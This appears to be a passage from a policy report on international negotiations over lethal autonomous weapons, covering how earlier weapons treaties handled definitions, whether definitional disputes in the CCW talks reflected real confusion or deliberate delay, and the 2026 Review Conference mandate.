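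Under this structure, the treaty would ban everything within the definition, so the burden shifted to any government that wanted to keep a munition to explain why it was safe enough to exclude. Don MacKay of New Zealand, who led the talks on the definition, questioned each proposal's humanitarian effects in open meetings and often asked an explosives expert for a technical opinion. Borrie writes that many in the room saw most of the proposed criteria as attempts to justify existing stockpiles. One such criterion, a self-destruct mechanism, had already lost credibility in Vienna, where researchers presented test and field data on the M85, a submunition used by Israel. Some versions of the M85 had such a mechanism.

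Some users of the weapon had also proposed a reliability threshold, such as a failure rate below one per cent, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*. A failure rate depends heavily on the conditions of the test. The final text instead relies mostly on features that an engineer can check on the munition itself. As EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cluster Munitions* sets them out, an excluded munition must have all five:

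- fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- a weight of more than four kilograms for each submunition
- submunitions that each detect and engage a single target object
- an electronic self-destruction mechanism in each submunition
- an electronic self-deactivating feature in each submunition

On the Thursday of the first week, MacKay offered a version without the weight limit, but the limit returned in the second week. The conference accepted the definition as part of a package on 28 May. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Summary Record of Sixteenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) reports that Jamaica still thought paragraph 2(c) should not be included, and that Austria wanted later meetings to check whether the approach met humanitarian concerns. Fixed numbers also let manufacturers know exactly what they may build. They may build a munition with nine submunitions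 of slightly over four kilograms each, if it has the other required features, but not one with ten.

The third criterion helps to exclude from the definition weapons such as the German SMArt 155, whose submunitions use sensors to find and hit individual vehicles. In 2008 negotiators treated the ability to find a target as a safeguard because it made the weapon more accurate. In the debate over LAWS, the same ability may make a weapon autonomous, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) lists certain anti-armour weapons among existing autonomous ones. A technical feature can therefore help to exempt a weapon from one treaty but bring it under another, depending on the harm each treaty is meant to prevent.

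### A function that software can add

The six treaties contradict the claim that states need a finished definition before they negotiate, but they do not show that negotiators can begin with no common idea of the weapon. Everyone in Oslo could recognise a landmine, and the argument was about borderline cases. States disagreed much more about how much autonomy a weapon needs to count as autonomous, so delegates to the UN talks had more reason to describe their subject first. The comparison also leaves out failed negotiations, so it cannot show how often a dispute over definitions prevented a treaty.

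Technical thresholds are harder to write and check for autonomy than for submunitions, which an inspector can weigh. Autonomy is a function, and an army may be able to add it to a drone with a software update that changes nothing on the outside. Design tests are also weaker for drones, because programmers can keep changing them after they leave the factory. Quantity helps in applying the purpose test for biological agents, since a tonne of bacteria is evidence of a weapons programme. It would be of little help with a targeting program, because one copy is as useful as a thousand. The mine ban's rule on improvised devices applies better to autonomous weapons, because it depends on how a device functions rather than what its maker intended.

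Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model because it banned one use of lasers without stopping work on the rest. The report argued that a ban on fully autonomous weapons could likewise leave civilian robotics alone, restricting research only where the technology was exclusively for such weapons or explicitly intended for them. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that the report failed to address crucial distinctions between the two weapons. By definition, blinding lasers cause a single effect, and the Pentagon could give them up while keeping its laser range-finders and target designators, whereas selecting and engaging targets is a general ability that many existing weapons already have. A later summary, Stop Killer Robots' *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, argues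 more modestly that earlier treaties can supply individual elements but that none is a complete model.

The decision rules also differed. When a conference can vote, a single government cannot block a definition because it wants its own weapon left out. At the 1997 mine conference, a two-thirds majority could settle a point if consensus failed, and only states that had endorsed a comprehensive ban could vote. The United States asked for exceptions to the definition and did not get them. The draft rules for Dublin also allowed voting, which worried states that wanted broader exclusions.

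The laser protocol is the closest parallel to the LAWS talks in this respect, because the CCW adopted it by consensus for a weapon that no army had yet used in battle. Its negotiators could settle the definition in nine days because the United States had decided just before the conference that it could accept a ban. Most of the definition they adopted used American wording.

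## Whether the disputes were a real obstacle or a means of delay

Delegates defined a blinding laser in nine days once the United States could accept a ban, while those in the LAWS talks argued over terms for more than a decade. Either autonomy was harder to define, or some governments did not want the argument to end.

### What each explanation predicts

If unclear terms were a real obstacle, the confusion should appear on all sides, including among allies and among governments that want a treaty. Governments that complained of vagueness should have offered their own wording. Once others had clarified a term, the governments that complained about it should have moved closer to negotiations, or at least dropped the complaint.

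If the disputes were a means of delay, demands for clarity should have come mainly from opponents of a treaty, who would have made a new demand each time other delegates met the last one. A stalling government might also have asked for something nobody could supply, or rejected a clear definition when someone offered one.

Much of what governments do in the talks is consistent with either a real concern or a wish to delay. A government that fears a ban would cover its air defences will ask for a narrow definition and resist a treaty, and so will a government that only wants to gain time. How a government behaves after others have answered its objection is better evidence of its reasons.

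A dispute over wording can also be ordinary bargaining. In September 2025 Varella wondered whether some defenders of the word "lethal" wanted to prolong the debate indefinitely or to get an instrument that covered very few weapons. Varella acknowledged that others might have a legitimate technical concern. A government that would sign a narrow treaty is not stalling when it argues for one, even if the treaty would achieve little.

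### Signs of real confusion

The most common description of an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. *Complications of a Common Language* (Ekelhof, 2017) pointed out that people interpret "autonomy", "target selection and attack" and "human intervention" inconsistently, so a shared vocabulary can make the discussion harder. Two delegations may both accept the description even if one counts writing the target profile as human intervention and the other counts only approving the strike. They notice the difference when they apply it to a particular weapon, perhaps years later. The confusion over "identify" in 2025 was of this kind, and treaty supporters were as susceptible to it as opponents.

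Some scholars thought language was the main problem. Canellas and Haga (2016), in *Lost in Translation*, argued that the first three expert meetings had made little or no progress fundamentally because the participants had no common technical language, and so could not identify where they disagreed or which solutions already had general support. Austin Wyatt, in an article published by Air University, wrote that the definition was arguably one of the major obstacles to an international response.

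The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who once worked for the US Department of Defense, also wanted to define the weapons before changing policy, according to Penn Political Science. In an essay on the ethics of these weapons, he called the concept of LAWS extremely broad and divided it into munitions (such as a missile that finds its own target), platforms (such as a vehicle that carries several weapons) and operational systems (such as one that plans a whole battle). An argument about accountability that is convincing for battle-planning software may be much weaker for a missile, so people who argue about "LAWS" in general can misunderstand each other even if none of them wants to delay the talks.

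The same confusion occurs where nobody is negotiating a treaty. In *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a US military research institute, complained that people still conflate "automatic", "remote" and "autonomous" in military briefings and planning. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview about a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, Horowitz objected to the company's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because "nobody knows what they mean". Officers preparing a briefing have no reason to prolong talks in Geneva, so their confusion is good evidence that the terms are difficult.

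Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, offers a different diagnosis. In the first two or three years, delegates struggled to separate LAWS from remotely piloted drones and from the idea of robots that replace soldiers one for one. Sauer thinks they were also wrong to seek a list of features that separates LAWS from other weapons. Arms control traditionally defines a type of hardware and then counts or bans it, as the treaty on conventional forces in Europe did. But almost any weapon can have autonomous functions, and an inspector can't see them from outside. Sauer therefore wanted states to decide which tasks in an attack humans must keep. On this account, the difficulty was real, but a better definition of the hardware would not have removed it.

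According to Sauer, diplomats and scholars broadly accepted an approach based on the functions a machine performs by about 2020, but the Group still failed to agree on substantive conclusions in 2021. This counts against Canellas and Haga's claim that the missing language was the fundamental cause of the deadlock, although delegates who shared the approach still disagreed about which functions to list.

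### The worry about air defences

Many governments, not only the great powers, had reason to worry that a careless definition would cover weapons they already had. In 2015 Horowitz and Paul Scharre counted at least thirty countries with defensive systems that can fire in an autonomous mode under human supervision. By 2026, Horowitz estimated that about forty militaries had fielded autonomous weapons such as the Phalanx, a ship's close-in gun.

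Sauer recounts that, early in the talks, some of these governments proposed classifying such defences as "automatic", meaning stationary machines that repeat a few programmed actions against incoming munitions, within tight limits and in a controlled setting. "Autonomous" weapons would have more time and more room to manoeuvre. But engineers have no agreed boundary between the two terms and often use them interchangeably. This fits the explanation that the disputes were a real obstacle, because these governments offered wording and it failed for a technical reason.

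How precise a definition must be depends on the rule. A 2018 working paper by BAKS, the German government's academy for security policy, considered whether states should restrict the development of autonomous weapons or only their use. It concluded that rules on development would need a clear definition of what they cover, and noted that some defensive weapons, such as those against rockets, are no cause for concern. An engineer has to know whether a design is lawful before anyone has used it, while a commander can also consider where the weapon is and what it will attack. Governments therefore have a better case for asking for a precise definition before accepting a ban on development than before discussing limits on use.

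The problem of air defences also had a fairly simple solution. In *Stopping Killer Robots*, Sauer suggested in 2016 that states could exempt defensive systems whose only purpose is to protect human life by attacking incoming munitions. The exemption would cover a gun that fires only at shells and missiles, but not a Patriot battery, which can also shoot down crewed aircraft. Governments would have had to negotiate the harder cases, but they could have done so while drafting the rules.

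Spain and Sweden both operate Patriot, an air defence system that Sauer lists among those capable of firing without human input, yet both joined the 42 states that declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate. Concern about such systems is a good reason to ask for an exemption, but it does not explain why a government would refuse to negotiate at all.

### Signs of delay

Campaigners suspected early on that the disputes were a means of delay. At the expert meeting of April 2016, many delegations said they needed clear definitions of autonomous weapons and of meaningful human control before they could move forward. Acheson (2016), in *What we talk about when we talk about autonomous weapons*, observed that many of the same delegations then avoided practical definitions, perhaps to describe weapons so futuristic that no rule would ever affect their own plans. Wendell Wallach,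 a Yale ethicist who spoke at the meeting, thought some delegations were making the matter more complex than it was.

A government that asks for a definition and then proposes one that covers nothing may be trying to stall, but it may also want a treaty that would not restrict it. The alternative on offer in 2016 was also less clear than campaigners believed. Richard Moyes of Article 36 proposed defining the weapons as systems with elements of autonomy that operate without meaningful human control, which would have seemed vague to anyone who already found "meaningful human control" vague.

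Sauer also believed that some participants deliberately complained about the missing definition to justify "political heel-dragging", but named no government and cited no evidence of intent. Sauer is not a neutral observer, as a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which co-founded the campaign against these weapons. Still, Sauer treated the conceptual difficulty as real and did not dismiss every complaint as an excuse.

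Human Rights Watch (2026) and two allied groups blamed the stalemate largely on abuse of the consensus rule. They said in November 2026 that states had by then clarified the core issues. A government can block decisions without disputing any definition, so the accusation is stronger evidence that some states obstructed the talks than that they used definitions to do so.

Russia's record is the best evidence that demands shifted. In November 2017 it expressed concern about conflicting definitions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*. The International Business Times reported that Russia also said it would not comply with any ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Five months later Russia asked for a detailed working definition. During the negotiation of the Group's 2019 report, Russia said it was "premature" to discuss the weapons' dangers before anyone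 had produced them, and argued that autonomy was not a central feature of LAWS, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Russia, United States attempt to legitimize killer robots*.

It is hard to see how a government that wanted to define lethal autonomous weapons could deny that autonomy was central to them, since without it there is almost nothing to define. A government that had already rejected any prohibition was also unlikely to change its position because someone supplied the wording. These accounts come partly from campaigners, who may have reported Russia's arguments at their weakest. Overall, Russia's objections changed more than its opposition to new rules did, although in 2026 it made some constructive suggestions, including one that broadened the text to cover systems whose parts sit in separate units.

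A milder example comes from 2022, when South Korea said that the common understanding of autonomous weapons was still at an early stage. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2*, delegates that same week discussed principles and good practices that South Korea had proposed with Australia, Canada, Japan, the UK and the US. South Korea therefore seems to have understood the weapons well enough to propose principles for them. It could reply that a mistake about scope does less damage in a list of good practices than in a binding ban. That is true, but its objection would then be to binding rules on an unclear class of weapons, which it could have addressed by helping to make the class clearer.

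### The British refusal of 2024

In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems reported that the UK's lack of an operational definition of autonomous weapons made it harder for the country to make meaningful policy and take full part in international discussions. Other states had adopted flexible definitions that did not depend on particular technologies, and the committee saw no good reason why the UK could not do the same.

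It recommended two definitions. A "fully" autonomous system would need nothing more from its operator after activation to identify, select and attack targets with lethal force. A "partially" autonomous system would have varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in functions such as identification, classification, interception and engagement.

The government refused in February 2024. In the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), ministers wrote that they respected the committee's argument but did not intend to adopt "an official or operative definition of AWS at this time". They gave these reasons:

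- **The risk of a ban:** people in the debate tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a new legal instrument prohibiting certain systems. Ministers called this "a threat to UK Defence interests" and thought the timing could not be worse, because of Russian action in Ukraine and growing bellicosity among possible enemies. They added that they did not attribute this intention to the committee.
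- **Existing law:** IHL already prohibited the irresponsible and unethical conduct that worried the committee.
- **What a definition leaves out:** the proposed definitions looked at what a system could do in one part of its life, regardless of controls at other points. A definition alone could not determine whether a weapon complied with IHL, and it did not support a presumption towards a ban.
- **Unused capabilities:** an argument for a ban could catch systems that were prevented from acting autonomously in practice, merely because of their "underlying system potential". Ministers considered this an unacceptable constraint.
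- **Adversaries:** hostile states would use international pressure and legal instruments to constrain legitimate research while pursuing unsafe uses themselves, so the UK had to keep its freedom to develop lawful defences.

The point about unused capabilities is a real problem of definition, which would arise for any drone with an autonomous setting that its owner never switches on. The committee could have addressed it by changing a few words. The risk of a ban is a different kind of reason, because any definition clear enough to use in a treaty would carry that risk. The ministers acknowledged that definitions help policymaking and discussion, but declined to adopt one partly because it might help bring about a ban they did not want.

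In the same reply, the UK government explained the term it used for its own good conduct but left undefined the term that others might use for a prohibition. It committed the UK to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which it said occurs wherever authorised and suitably qualified people use their judgment to influence, direct or limit a system.

In November 2017 the UK called for a collective definition while supporting its own very demanding one, which required a system to understand high-level intent. By 2024, a select committee was offering a much lower threshold, and the government no longer wanted any definition. Opponents of a treaty can therefore either ask for a definition before agreeing to negotiate or withhold one so that nobody has a basis for negotiations. The UK did both within seven years. This shows that its support for a definition depended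 on the consequences, but it does not prove that the 2017 request was insincere, because the war in Ukraine had since changed the UK's view of the threat.

Members of the House of Lords disagreed about the government's approach in a 2024 debate. According to Computer Weekly, some wanted much more caution and others wanted fewer restraints so that the UK could get ahead of its adversaries. The reply came from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which lost office that July. Two years later, under Labour, the UK asked the Group to describe LAWS by what they "can" do, the kind of test that the reply had criticised. The UK did not block the characterization that the Group adopted.

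### Ten states compared

If the disputes were mainly about avoiding a treaty, governments that sought a narrow scope should also have resisted binding rules. The table compares ten states' positions on scope and on binding rules. Its last column draws on the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* for 2024, and on two accounts of November 2026: Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report.

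| State | Scope it sought | Stance on binding rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Broad since 2012 (selects and engages unaided), though it wanted lethal force mentioned in 2026 | Rejected negotiations in 2018; opposed in 2026 |
| Russia | Narrow: no existing systems, and lethality as a condition | Rejected negotiations in 2018; opposed in 2026 |
| China | Very narrow: five characteristics, later a design primarily for killing people | Offered to ban that class; open to a protocol in 2026 |
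| India | Narrow: "designed to", with lethal force | Opposed or undecided in 2024 |
| Israel | Narrow: "designed to", with lethal force, "integral" components only | Rejected negotiations in 2018; opposed in 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Very narrow at first, no definition in 2024, a capability test in 2026 | Rejected negotiations in 2018; preferred a non-binding text in 2026 |
| France | Very narrow in 2016, broad by 2026 | Rejected negotiations in 2018; ready to negotiate in 2025; preferred a non-binding text in 2026 |
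| Pakistan | Broad | Ready to negotiate in 2025 |
| Brazil | Broad | Co-sponsored a proposal for binding rules in 2026 |
| Austria | Broad | Co-sponsored a proposal for binding rules in 2026 |

Six of the ten states fit the pattern. Russia, India and Israel wanted a narrow scope and resisted or hesitated over binding rules, while Pakistan, Brazil and Austria wanted a broad scope and were ready to negotiate. The ten are prominent states, not a random sample, so the proportion means little. The pattern is also as consistent with a sincere fear of broad rules as with delay, so the states that depart from it are more informative.

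The United States does not fit the delay explanation well. It told the Group in 2017 that no working definition was needed, and it kept the same low threshold in its own policy for fourteen years. Both would be unlikely if it wanted to stall by arguing about definitions. It did object to some terms. In 2019, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, it joined Russia in opposing language that treated human control and autonomy as critical issues. But its main argument was that existing law was mostly sufficient, and Just Security's *An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons* identifies the dispute over that claim as the core of the deadlock.

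We cannot infer from the low American threshold alone that it was chosen strategically, because the ICRC's threshold is almost the same and the ICRC wants bans. A low threshold could still help a government that opposes a general ban. If a ship's gun from the 1980s and a new munition that learns both count as autonomous weapons, the government can present the munition as a continuation of something familiar, and a general ban looks absurd.

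China sought the narrowest definition but was still more open to a ban than the United States or Russia. It listed the same five defining characteristics in 2018 and 2022, so it was not replacing one demand with another. China appears to have wanted a treaty, but one that required it to give up nothing, which would be a poor result for anyone hoping to restrain these weapons.

France is the best example of clarification changing a government's position. Once the talks had separated scope from prohibition, France gave up its narrow description and its refusal to negotiate, and it joined the 42 states in 2025. Those states did not say that the result had to be binding, so France could prefer a non-binding text in November 2026 without contradicting itself. France's final position is not entirely clear from Antena 3, which also describes European states in general as supporting a new protocol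 or open to one. In any case, clearer terms seem to have brought France into the drafting without persuading it to accept new law.

Treaty supporters also cared about the quality of definitions. In September 2025 Austria warned that adopting a poor definition for the sake of consensus could damage the discussion "for decades or even centuries". It preferred waiting to accepting weak wording, but nobody supposes it wanted to prevent a treaty. Austria was one of the seven states that proposed negotiations on binding rules in 2026. Another was Belgium, which had submitted a paper working towards a definition in 2017.

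A wider set of governments supported regulation before the Group had agreed on any description of the weapons. When the UN Secretary-General asked for views in 2024, 58 of the 91 replies received by that August came from states or groups of states, according to Stop Killer Robots (2024). The campaign counted 47 of the 58 as favouring some form of prohibition or regulation. The lack of an agreed definition did not prevent them from forming a view. But Ekelhof's point also applies here, because the 47 may have different weapons in mind when they support regulating "autonomous weapons".

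### Sincere and convenient at once

Governments rarely explain their motives as openly as the British ministers did, and they may have several. The engineers in a defence ministry may find a definition unworkable while their minister welcomes another year without rules. A diplomat who then raises the engineers' objection in Geneva is expressing a sincere concern that also helps the minister by delaying the talks.

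How hard a government tried to solve the problem it complained of helps show whether its objection was sincere. A government that is using an objection to delay talks has little reason to suggest a remedy, since it would lose the objection if others accepted it. In August 2026, Czechia asked for more precision about air defences and said which systems it was worried about, so other delegates could look for wording that excluded them. Pakistan objected to the phrase "specific group of targets" and offered several ways to fix it. Russia insisted in 2017 and 2019 on waiting until someone had produced the weapons, which gave other delegates nothing to draft.

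Even this test can mislead, because a small delegation may lack the lawyers to write alternatives, and a clever one can propose wording that it knows others will reject. A preference for non-binding rules does not prove obstruction either. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes policymakers who value political declarations and guidance as steps in a longer process, because these can influence behaviour and help prepare for later law.

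Supporters of strict rules also choose definitions that suit them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* criticises opponents of autonomous weapons for using an overly broad definition when they argue that such weapons can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. A broad definition makes the problem look larger and gives a treaty more to regulate. Anyone who distrusts a narrow definition because it suits Russia should be equally wary of a broad one that suits the campaigners. It is fairer to judge both by whether they cover the weapons that cause the problem.

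### Military interest and the veto

The consensus rule and the military value of autonomous weapons may be enough to explain the deadlock, whether the disputes were a real obstacle or a means of delay. The rule lets one government stop a treaty, and several governments expect great advantages from these weapons. Sauer lists the main ones: a single operator can direct dozens or hundreds of machines, the machines can attack in swarms, they can work without a radio link that an enemy might jam or detect, and they react faster than any remotely controlled system. Blinding lasers were a niche weapon by comparison, and armies could partly replace landmines and cluster munitions with other weapons. Scharre similarly observed in Discover's *Forget Bans* that campaigners were telling great powers to give up a technology those powers considered central to future wars.

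This account explains why the firmest opponents include states with advanced military technology, and why they could hold out against a large majority. In November 2026, according to Khaama Press, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. These states had also opposed rules openly. Five governments explicitly rejected negotiations in April 2018, so they did not need a dispute over definitions to conceal their opposition.

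China's proposal that month is further evidence. It would have banned only the use of weapons that hardly any army wanted, yet the same five governments rejected negotiations. If they had objected only to a broad scope, they could have tried to limit the talks to China's definition. They may have feared that the scope would grow once negotiations began, as the British ministers later feared that any definition would become the starting point for a ban. But that is an objection to negotiating at all, and a clearer definition would not resolve it.

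Interests and the veto explain only part of the deadlock. Even states that wanted a treaty were confused over "identify", and France changed its position although it still had a large arms industry in 2026. A government's interest in a treaty also depends partly on which weapons it covers, since a navy may need automatic guns but not weapons that nobody can switch off. The veto also matters less outside the CCW. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025) found that new processes were gaining ground while the CCW remained pre-eminent, so treaty supporters who stayed in Geneva presumably wanted the main military powers inside the treaty.

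The opponents also seem to have had different motives. According to Antena 3, diplomats at the Review Conference in November 2026 accused Russia of deliberately obstructing the talks and acting in bad faith, but said that the American delegation had tried to reach consensus. This fits the two countries' earlier records. Russia kept changing its objections, while the United States gave much the same reasons for years and became more willing to describe the weapons.

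The evidence up to the summer of 2026 therefore suggests that disagreement over many of the words was a real obstacle, and that the disputes were also used for delay, most clearly by Russia. Neither would have been enough to cause the deadlock if the leading military powers had wanted new law. But as long as the Group had no agreed description, any government could say it was waiting for one, and nobody could show that it would refuse to negotiate even with one.

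## What agreement on wording changed in 2026

On 4 September 2026 the Group adopted a characterization of LAWS by consensus, so governments could no longer give the lack of one as a reason for waiting. Ten weeks later the Review Conference had to decide whether to open negotiations. If the lack of a characterization had been holding up a treaty, the governments that complained about it should have been more willing to negotiate by then.

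### What the Group deleted to reach consensus

Before the final session, Belgium warned delegates against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks. Delegates still deleted a good deal of text. On 3 September the Chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft without its former paragraph 34, which Austria said covered manufacturing, among other things. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. He therefore removed the paragraph and left the matter to possible later negotiations.

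Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum it needed to move forward and warned that further cuts could put the whole package at risk. More cuts followed within a day and a half. For example, the Group dropped the reference to reliability before it adopted the report, although Armenia had welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability.

At the preparatory committee the following week, delegations described what else had been cut from the text, according to the United Nations transcript. Ireland was disappointed to lose the language on the role of ethics and on the legal review of systems after modification. Norway and France pointed to the removal of limits, still in the Chair's September drafts, on a system's freedom to change its own mission parameters. Brazil thought the Group had diluted the prohibitions and failed to acknowledge that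 existing law already forbids weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

Austria said that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, names the United States and Russia, whose delegates spent about fifteen hours editing the text and removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike. The United States attributed some of the gaps to the Group needing more time on questions such as when and how to review a modified system. Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it considered central but still called the report an important foundation.

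Paragraph 25 stayed in the text. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report based on the official documents, says the paragraph excludes a system from the definition if the people responsible for an attack determine both the specific target and the timing. Under that wording, a munition that waits two days for one chosen tank would probably count as a LAWS, because people chose its target but not the timing of the attack.

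The deletions make the agreement on scope less impressive. Governments accepted a description of the weapons after removing many of the duties that might have gone with it, so accepting it did not put any country's arsenal at risk.

### Two recommendations and two readings of them

The Group recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to future discussions, and decide by consensus how the Group should continue. It did not recommend negotiations. The ICRC's delegate told the preparatory committee that the old mandate was over and that the only sensible next step was to create the instrument the elements belonged to. Panama suggested that if the parties merely renewed the mandate, they should cut the Group's meetings to five days at most.

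Other governments saw the report as a reason to continue the expert work. The United States praised the characterization as flexible and clear, and said it had long eluded the Group. It asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups on particular legal and technical questions. India wanted time for more deliberation and for states to compare how they were applying the elements at home. Russia welcomed the report and hoped the conference would endorse it. In the same speech, it said that its position on regulation had not changed and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions.

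Colombia and Ireland counted the Chair's explanation of paragraph 25 as part of the basis for future work. Their support gives the explanation somewhat more weight than it would have from the silence that followed it on 4 September, but the two delegations do not represent all 128.

### Growing support for negotiations

In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate. They submitted their statement as a working paper to the parties' meeting that November, calling the rolling text a work in progress but a sufficient basis for fulfilling the Group's mandate (United Nations, 2025). In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate.

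Supporters became more specific in October, when 50 states called for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. France, Germany and Italy joined the call, but the United Kingdom did not. A week later, the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, voted on a resolution urging the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument. 日本時事新聞 reported that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it and China abstained.

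| Date | Supporters | What they supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | 42 states | Negotiations on the basis of the rolling text |
| August 2026 | More than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties | The same |
| Group's final session, 2026 | 47 states in a statement read by Brazil, and the African parties in another | Negotiations within the CCW |
| 22 October 2026 | 50 states | A time-limited mandate to draft a protocol |
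| 29 October 2026 | 163 states, with 5 against and 9 abstaining | Moving to negotiations on an instrument |
| Middle of the Review Conference | 98 states | A legally binding instrument |

The last figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. It is lower than the First Committee's 163 partly because the General Assembly includes many states outside the CCW, and partly because a government could vote for "an instrument" without wanting a binding one. After the conference, the ICRC still urged states to deliver on the call by 163 of them, according to Anews.

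Support for negotiations had already risen from 42 states to more than 70 while delegates were still arguing over the characterization, so the agreement of 4 September could not have caused that part of the growth. Those governments thought a draft description was enough to start negotiations.

### The rival mandates

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed a non-binding document, arguing that states could apply it at once, without ratification, and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It added that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

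Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a protocol on 13 November. They wanted delegates to settle the remaining questions during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also called for urgent work on a binding instrument. A conference document contained a less hurried proposal for a protocol. The table, based on 日本時事新聞's reporting, compares these proposals with the eventual decision.

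| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft for the parties' meeting in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft for the parties' meeting in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument, "without prejudging its nature" | Report to the parties' meeting in 2028 | 10 days a year |

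Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the American timetable, saying that states could agree a treaty in fifteen months, according to РБК-Україна. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* says France was trying to build support for an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions. This may explain why France joined the October call for a draft protocol but appears in other reports among the governments that preferred a non-binding agreement.

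### Procedure first

Russia delayed the conference before delegates reached any of these proposals. On Monday 16 November, it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the dispute disrupted the opening day. The parties then met informally behind closed doors for much of the week. On Thursday, Russia demanded changes to passages of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons.

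The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They also did not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the purpose of a Review Conference. The final document records these failures without naming the states that objected. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president to protest the exclusion of several non-parties from the negotiations, according to Antena 3.

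Disputes of this kind predate the Group's report. Russia had restricted observers in 2024, and Reaching Critical Will described a similar dispute over observers and informal meetings in November 2025. This method of obstruction did not depend on definitions, so the agreement on paragraph 25 did not remove it.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drafting. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, and criticizes both governments. At the start of the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets around all the operative parts. They had also proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

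On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone knew what the term meant, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. During the night, supporters of a treaty first accepted a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions on the presumption that the result would be a protocol, then gave up that presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft mandate was still for the Group to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

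Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed only that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

It is less certain how isolated Russia was. In *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, an AFP report carried by HeadTopics, an anonymous diplomat said only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied in effect that nobody was innocent and suggested other countries stood behind Russia. Both may be right, because a government that dislikes a proposal need not block it if another government is certain to do so.

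### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

Under the decision, the Group must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that sets out the principles and requirements of IHL for LAWS and how states should carry them out. The Group must consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states follow it, and whether they need to codify the law and develop it further. In its report to the parties' 2028 meeting, the Group must recommend, also by consensus, a legal form for the text, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

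The parties endorsed the elements of 4 September. The Group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. The parties estimated that ten days of meetings would cost $348,700 and added one full-time post to the CCW's support unit.

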